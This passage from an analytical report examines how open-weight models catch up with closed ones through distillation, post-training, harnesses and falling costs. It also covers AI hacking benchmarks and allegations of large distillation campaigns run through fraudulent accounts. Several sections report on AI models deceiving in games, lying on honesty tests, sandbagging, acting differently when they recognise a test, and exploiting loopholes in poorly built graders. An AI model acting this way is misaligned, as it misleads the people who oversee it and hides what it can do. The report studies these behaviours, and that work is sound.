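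A model's rate of deception therefore doesn't carry over from one setting to another. GLM-5.2's 78% is useful for comparing it with other models in the same game, but it doesn't predict how often GLM-5.2 would mislead a company that used it to write software. Models may also behave differently in a game because they recognise that it is one.

### Does deception rise with general ability?

The ability to deceive probably spreads from closed to open-weight models. The sandbagging results suggest this, as does the improvement in AI phishing between 2023 and 2024, although the two phishing trials differed in more than the models they used. Deception also draws on skills that developers want for other reasons, such as planning ahead and modelling what another person knows.

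The evidence on propensity is less consistent. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computation lied more often on MASK (a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computation and honesty), even though they were more accurate about the facts (a correlation of about 0.87). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models, had the lowest rate of lying in the table. In *Four Bridges*, the two larger Claude models deceived more than the smallest one, while OpenAI's middle model deceived far less than either its larger or its smaller model. Greater ability does not make a model honest, but a developer's training choices seem to matter more than ability.

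### Why there is no lag in months

AISI could estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking because it gave the same tasks to several generations of both. Most deception studies test only one generation, and each uses a different scale. Concordia's monitoring does follow models over time, but it reports levels of honesty, not the dates when open-weight models reached a given skill.

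For phishing, the measurement would require a large study. Researchers would need to give several generations of open and closed models the same information about similar targets, and send enough emails to detect differences between the models. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 12% click rate requires about 3,800 recipients per model, so a study of five open and five closed models would need nearly 40,000 people. Czybik and colleagues had 3,310 recipients for all their AI-personalised emails.

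A test of how well models deceive overseers would have to score success, for instance by how often a fixed group of reviewers failed to notice that a model had hidden something. Researchers would also have to overcome refusals, since a model that declines to deceive looks the same as one that can't. Refusals are easier to overcome in open-weight models, which testers can retrain, so a careless comparison could make closed models look less able than they are. A model that is good at deception might also use that ability to score badly on purpose, a problem that hacking tests mostly avoid.

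A lag in propensity would mean little even with perfect data. Developers compete to make models better at programming, and open-weight models follow the leaders, but nobody is competing to build the model that deceives most often without being asked. Fable 5, at 100%, and Terra, at 6%, both come from leading closed developers, so it isn't clear which of them GLM-5.2 would be catching up with. It makes more sense to ask whether one model's propensities pass to another.

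### How propensities pass between models

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, copies habits that are visible in those outputs and, under some conditions, can also copy habits that are not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues that revealed this second kind of copying. They prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers such as "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

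Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights. One step of training the student to match the teacher changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

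Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input, so even training on number sequences moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, leaves it the same distance away. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher have different base models, because weights in the same position then do different jobs. The calculation also covers only one small step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be, which fits the finding that students pick up the trait only sometimes.

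*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, a developer that retrains all of a model's weights might not pass on a teacher's hidden traits, even if the two models share a base.

This makes hidden transfer between rival companies unlikely. Z.ai and Moonshot train their own base models, so a GLM or Kimi model trained on Claude's answers should not pick up Claude's hidden traits in this way. The risk is greater among models that people build from the same open-weight base, and within a company that uses one version of a model to train the next.

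Visible habits and errors can spread between models that don't share a base model. Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models, from ByteDance, Tencent, Google and Alibaba, on ordinary instructions mixed with some wrong medical answers. When wrong answers made up only 1% of the mix, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B became about 30 points more dishonest on part of MASK, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS about 24 points. In related tests, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. These changes are measured against the original models, so some of the increase may come from the retraining itself. Still, dishonesty rose in all four models, so a company that distills a rival's answers could make its own model more dishonest by failing to filter out mistakes.

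Such a habit can then pass to every application built on the model, though anyone with the weights can try to remove it. Casey and colleagues tried this on the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which deceived in 86% of games against a different set of opponents. They adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran, and the deception rate fell to zero. But the model then got a food room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%. Slow hosting and trusting opponents may explain part of that loss, but a user who cares only about winning would have little reason to make the change.

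## Distillation: training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to improve it. Some American officials regard it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. It probably makes up for much of the Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. It works better for ordinary programming than for the hardest kinds of hacking, which closed models rarely demonstrate to outsiders.

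### From prompts to a trained student

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student has usually already been trained on a large body of text, and distillation adds skills to it in five steps.

1. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty programs. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts typical collections at around a million prompts. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, adds that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get.
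2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Worked solutions are more useful than bare results because the student can learn the method from them. Closed services usually hide their models' full reasoning, so distillers try to make the teacher write it out anyway.
3. It filters the answers, discarding those that are wrong, repeated or badly written. A program can check a calculation or run a piece of code, but for many other tasks a model has to do the grading.
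4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain. This is supervised fine-tuning.
5. It has the student practise by reinforcement learning. The student attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can use it for training repeatedly.

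*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also makes the later practice more productive. Suppose a student that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts gets 64 attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 6%, so it usually has nothing to learn from. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 99.9%.

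In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that a stronger model's answers can't replace the attempts a student model must generate itself during reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation. The stronger model can grade them, but Lambert doubts that this helps much.

### Training on text or on probabilities

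At each point in an answer, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and then picks one. Somebody using a closed model through its API sees only the tokens it picked. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y₁, y₂, … of that kind, fine-tuning adjusts the student to minimise

L_text = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here p_S is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same thing.

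"Distillation" originally meant something more demanding. In the technical sense, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes from today's looser one, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution p_T:

L_full = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log p_S(v | x, y₍<t₎)

The second sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With the full distribution, one training step changes each word's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is 0.2 for the first word and -0.1 for each of the other two. With only the text, if the teacher happened to pick the first word, the changes are proportional to 0.5, -0.3 and -0.2, as if the teacher had given the other two words zero probability.

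If the teacher answered many times, the other words would turn up too, and the pushes would average out to the same as in the full method. Training on text alone therefore steers the student toward the same probabilities, but with much more noise. Even 100 samples of the teacher's word choice at that point would estimate its 70% only to within about nine percentage points either way.

According to Interconnects, closed services don't reveal enough about these probabilities for the full method, so a rival company must train on text instead and collect more of it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can see all the probabilities, which is one reason a good open-weight model can be a more convenient teacher than a slightly better closed one.

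### What the data costs

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes about 5,000 tokens per example, for a total of 4 billion. CNAS cites a different Epoch AI estimate, 6.4 billion tokens.

Suppose an outsider buys 4 billion tokens of answers at an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens. The answers would cost $80,000, or $160,000 if the buyer discarded half of what it collected and so had to buy twice as many. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through the 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for a student model with 32 billion weights. An AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need around 530 hours, which would cost about $1,600 at $3 an hour.

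The answers therefore cost far more than the training on them, and both cost very little compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model. But this comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the cost of reinforcement learning and of the student's base model, which had already been trained.

Distillers now need longer answers than they used to. *Lecture 7* lists 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens for Stanford Alpaca, a dataset from 2023, or about 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. Much of the difference is written-out reasoning.

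### What transfers and what doesn't

The smaller models trained on R1's answers show how much of its ability a smaller model can retain. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
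| Qwen-32B student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but scores little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. This is probably because a small model can learn to set out a solution and check its steps but cannot store the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

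Format and style transfer most easily. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Patterns of tool use also transfer, such as when to search a set of files and what to do after a command fails. In February 2026, Interconnects described Claude Opus 4.6 as an especially valuable teacher of such behaviour because no other model quite matched it. Developers probably gain the most from distillation when they enter a field where they have no training data of their own.

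A student can't copy a skill that is missing from the collected answers, either because the teacher refuses such requests or because the distiller never makes them. Imitation can also fail even when the examples are good, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

Lambert reports that smaller models often work better as teachers than the strongest ones, and that the developers of open training recipes have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models. Some teachers' answers make a student worse. A student can also overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a time, which Interconnects attributes largely to Anthropic distilling its own models well.

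### The allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges.

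| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers on censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, another American think tank. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

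The accusations are detailed, but they come from a competitor that used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, and only that competitor has the logs. The numbers also don't measure how much the collected answers improved the labs' models. Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. It estimated the volume from Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training.

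Other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically, as Just Security recounts, and Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

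The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said it had significantly shortened their development times and cut their costs. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

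The agencies offer little public evidence for that judgement, and some of their dates conflict. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But both supposed teachers came out in the second half of 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period they give.

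At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials responded to earlier complaints by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne, and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper.

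The Chinese side is right that distillation is ordinary. American companies routinely distil their own models, and academics have trained on the outputs of closed models for years without anyone taking action against them. American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). None of this answers the narrower charge that the Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around a supplier's restrictions.

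AsiaOne's sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Did filters keep exploits out of Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in general ability but could not fully exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained plenty of programming but few exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks. The testers switched those filters off for the closed models, so they measured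 skills that a distiller could rarely see.

The hypothesis depends first on whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have affected K3 because of the timing. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June until the end of the month, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left little time to collect answers, filter them and train. But the hypothesis could hold without Fable 5, because Moonshot could have used the answers it allegedly took from older Claude models. Those answers would have had the same gap if filters also protected the older models.

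K3's scores fit the hypothesis only loosely. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most general benchmarks but scored about 6 points lower on ExploitBench, so it does seem weaker at exploits than its general ability would suggest. But the shortfall is small, and the two scores come from separate reports whose set-ups may have differed. Most of the gap between K3 and the top American models comes from those models' lead over Opus 4.8. On the simulated network, K3 lagged by about five months, which is ordinary, even though filters would probably block many of the necessary steps there too.

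Moonshot may also have spent little effort on exploits. CNAS describes the same difficulty with Chinese models in general, which come closer to American models in programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would spending scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. No outside analyst has the base model or the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale.

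Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also failed to fully exploit any of the flaws, but its successor improved sharply after Z.ai had it practise hacking tasks. A lack of practice, the simpler explanation, was therefore probably enough to account for GLM-5.2's weakness, and it could account for K3's.

Filters may still have contributed, by making Z.ai and Moonshot acquire the skill themselves instead of copying it. If so, the delay was short, because GLM-5.3 came out a month after K3 and could build working exploits. Filters on attack requests also let ordinary programming requests through, and much of hacking is programming. *Adversarial Distillation*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that students can acquire a teacher's advanced coding ability but little or none of its safety training.

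### How much of the catch-up it explains

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI argues that to stay close behind, companies like these two must get far more out of each chip, using methods that help them more than they help the leaders. Distillation is one such method, because the leaders have no stronger outside model to learn from.

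The measured benefit of distillation varies greatly with the test. The students trained on R1's answers needed several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less for MATH. Broader comparisons show smaller gains. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its recipe included other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini did much worse on some benchmarks.

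Epoch AI concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation reduces the computation a follower needs by several times, but probably not ten times. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold reduction covers 48% of a tenfold gap in computation (log 3 / log 10), and a sixfold reduction covers 78%. Distillation could therefore cover more of the gap than any other single factor and still leave a good deal for the others. These percentages cover only computation, and a company's progress also depends on what its engineers do with the data.

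The companies' results don't match how much data they allegedly collected. According to Anthropic's February account, MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet DeepSeek set records for open-weight models on Epoch AI's general index and MiniMax did not. The lag was also shortest when R1 came out in January 2025, before the largest known campaigns. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the lag might have grown more without the campaigns.

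Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, considered distillation unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't copy a whole model. CNAS gives distillation more weight, arguing that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble unless it helped them. It also notes that China has a weaker industry for producing expert-written training data, which would make answers from American models harder to replace.

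Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese suppliers would fill that need if distillation ever stopped. It expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data. Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is already shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The public evidence supports the two insiders' description of distillation as one factor among several better than the official's view that it is the main one. Distillation may well be the biggest help a company gets when it enters a new field, though.

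### How well blocking could work

Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, checks customers' identities more strictly and shares warning signs with other companies. A single prompt rarely reveals distillation. The example Anthropic published asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might do, but tens of thousands of variations on the same request suggest distillation.

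Resellers make that pattern hard to see by spreading requests over many accounts and several cloud services and mixing them with ordinary traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Each company sees only its own part of the traffic. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts with the model's developer.

Stricter detection also flags innocent customers, as Toner warned. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 5 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 legitimate customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would spoil the training data without alerting them. With this detector, most of the customers receiving worse answers would be legitimate.

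Blocking only part of the collection may not achieve much either. If Anthropic had stopped 95% of the collection by Moonshot and MiniMax, 7.5 to 20 billion tokens would still have got through, by Interconnects' estimate. That is more than all the data DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The answers that got through might not have been the ones a distiller wanted most, but a company that expects to be blocked can collect the most valuable ones first.

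CNAS wants the government to make clear that companies can share warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law, and to penalise resellers. But existing export controls don't treat answers delivered through an API as a controlled item, so blacklisting a reseller might not stop American companies from serving it. According to Interconnects, fully preventing distillation "seems almost impossible" and restricting chip sales would do more.

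A developer can also withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers. This limits what others can copy, but the developer loses most of the model's sales. A follower could still copy from another closed service or an open-weight model. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has built a skill into its model and published the weights, all the others can distil the skill from that model.

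## Other causes of catching up: methods, computation and cost

Distillation probably makes up for only part of the followers' shortage of computation, so other causes must account for the rest. As Epoch AI argues, these causes narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders. The evidence is clearest for longer post-training. The falling cost of computation explains less than one might expect.

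### Published methods

OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights together with a paper describing its training. R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with its group:

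advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Older methods trained a second network to predict how well an answer would do, and GRPO saves that computation by using the group's average instead.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Other companies also released reasoning models within months of o1. R1 influenced Baidu's release policy too. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

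Developers kept borrowing each other's methods after R1. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5 on Business Wire lists DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique for processing long texts with less computation, among the model's features. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes K3 as the product of scaling up already known data, algorithms and tools, whereas R1 was a very quick switch to a new kind of model.

It is hard to say how many months DeepSeek's R1 paper saved other developers, because knowing that something is possible also helps. For example, a small academic team came fairly close to the performance of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, long before the R1 paper. If so, the paper mattered most to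 companies that could not have worked out the method so quickly.

Epoch AI doubts that shared knowledge favours followers by much, because leaders also read published papers and researchers move between companies in both directions. Using a method also takes time. A follower that understood a new model on its release day but needed three months to train its own would still be three months behind.

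### More post-training on the same base

Followers do not always need a new base model. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, states that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The two models came out about two months apart. Comparing them therefore shows how much post-training alone can add:

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
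| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long tasks on a command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Finding flaws and triggering them | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting flaws in V8 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Building exploits | 4.5 | 15.0 |

These are Z.ai's own results. The ExploitBench results seem credible, because Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (24.4% and 32.2%) match those the British and American institutes published in July. GLM-5.3 is still well behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.5%.

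Z.ai gave the model more practice in a wider range of environments, which are simulated workspaces with a task to complete. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model had to find out why a machine-learning pipeline was slow, fix it, and prove that the fix did not make the output worse. SiliconANGLE reports that some exercises took days.

Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. Z.ai built each grader without access to the reference solution, and trusted it only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. A poorly built grader would reward the model for exploiting loopholes instead of doing the task.

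Moonshot did the same two months later. On its Kimi website, the company describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", trained by reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects at once. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 56% to 61%. Z.ai reported a larger gain, but the two companies' tests are not comparable.

The leading developers also use post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training explains how GLM-5.3 improved so quickly, but it narrows the gap only if Z.ai gets more from it than OpenAI does.

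In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert suggests several reasons why Z.ai might be able to catch up. It can concentrate on the most valuable uses, such as programming, while OpenAI and Anthropic serve customers with many different needs. GLM-5.3 handles only text and scores well below other top models on general knowledge. Lambert also hears that American data companies sell Chinese developers many of the environments that American developers train on, which saves the Chinese developers from having to invent them, though he is unsure how large this trade is.

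He gives the most weight to how quickly companies release their models. Z.ai probably offers a model to customers within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months, so the lag between releases is shorter than the lag in development.

### From coding to hacking

A programmer looking for a bug reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs a test and revises the guess. An attacker looks for a flaw in much the same way, but then has to use it to take control of the program. Training a model on long programming tasks should therefore help it with hacking, even if none of the tasks is about hacking.

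GLM-5.3 supports this idea only in part. Z.ai called the model's hacking ability "emergent", but the company had deliberately added tasks that rewarded it for finding flaws. The surprise was that the model improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Part of that difference could come from compounding, as on the cyber ranges. If training raises the chance of success at each of an exploit's five steps from 60% to 80%, the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 33%. GLM-5.3's odds of success were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym, which mostly tests the early steps, and 3.7 times as high on ExploitGym.

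K3.1 Pro is a second example. Moonshot advertises the model's progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, but the model also matched Mythos 5 on a simulated company network. This is weaker evidence because the hundreds of subjects used in its training could easily have included security. To measure how much coding practice contributes by itself, researchers would have to train the same base model twice, once with the security tasks and once without.

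If coding practice contributes a lot to hacking ability, a developer could not easily avoid teaching it. Programming is among the most valuable uses of these models, and leaving out the security tasks would remove only part of that ability.

### Software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, stores its notes and lets it try again. Good harnesses spread quickly. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's tests on CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers. An open-weight model can therefore run in a leading lab's harness without access to that lab's model weights.

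Some results suggest that a good set-up can replace a good model. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could rediscover a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. PentesterLab (2026) mentions another project that used open models to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* disputes the AISLE result. The FreeBSD flaw was a textbook example of a common error, and AISLE had much less success with a harder flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. The article also describes trials in which several models failed to identify either of two flaws, and mostly failed even when the researchers pointed them to the right function.

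A harness also needs a model that can operate it. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow Niels Provos used to test whether openly available tools could replicate Mythos Preview's discovery of a flaw in OpenBSD. A small distilled Qwen model could not run the workflow, so he used the much larger GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers. Provos had added the faulty code himself in 1998 and knew where the flaw was, an advantage that someone searching for unknown flaws would not have.

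ndurner recounts that the internet company Cloudflare compared Mythos Preview with other frontier models using the same harness. The other models found interesting bugs and described them well, but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Better software had not removed the difference between the models at this step, which is the most dangerous.

Extra time did not close the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym. Kimi K3 built 36 exploits in two hours and 70 in six, while GLM-5.3 built 105 in two. GLM-5.2 built only 39 in six hours, so Z.ai's extra post-training for GLM-5.3 raised the number of exploits more than tripling the time did.

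Harnesses may also be losing importance. PentesterLab reports that the makers of Winfunc, a tool for finding flaws, are removing detailed instructions from it because current models can do more of the reasoning themselves. A harness probably helps an open-weight model most when the model is almost good enough for the job, and closed models can usually use the same harness.

### Chips, staff and spending

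Anthropic spends more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai, and OpenAI spends even more. These gaps are a poor guide to the cost of any one model, because most of a developer's computation goes to experiments and to serving customers.

According to published figures, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters active for each. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting post-training. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times as many. Z.ai therefore seems to face a gap of tenfold or more in the size of single training runs, as well as in total spending.

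Followers pay their researchers less, so their budgets go further. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much, so they can outbid DeepSeek for people willing to move. Lambert thinks Z.ai is probably much more efficient with computation than its American rivals, which he attributes to its close ties to Tsinghua University, where many of China's best computer scientists study.

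MiniMax and Z.ai follow the leading companies but still have to do their own research. They use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

### Falling cost helps leaders too

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls every year because chips improve and better methods need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

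They describe the process in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations b = f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a performance p = f_a(b), which depends on the training methods. Performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for training data.

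Falling costs can spread every capability without removing the leader's advantage. Suppose a dangerous capability requires a certain level of performance. The developer with the most money reaches that level first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually a single person can afford it. By then the richest developer has reached a higher level, because the same improvements let its money buy more performance.

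Spending more on a model brings less advantage if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task achieves almost nothing. Something similar could happen with attacks on poorly protected networks, where a better model would add little once a cheap one can reliably break in.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone trains their own models and that all developers have equally good methods. The first assumption fails when developers can use published weights, and the second fails when companies keep their methods secret. In 2019 OpenAI explained how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

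### What a few months of falling cost can explain

If the cost of reaching a given level halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is what the first developer paid. Take h as eight months for illustration. After four months the first developer's cost is 2^(4/8) = 1.4 times the follower's, and after seven months it is 2^(7/8) = 1.8 times. A lag of four to seven months would therefore let a follower match the leader with 55 to 71% of the leader's original budget. A follower with a tenth of that budget would have to wait almost 27 months.

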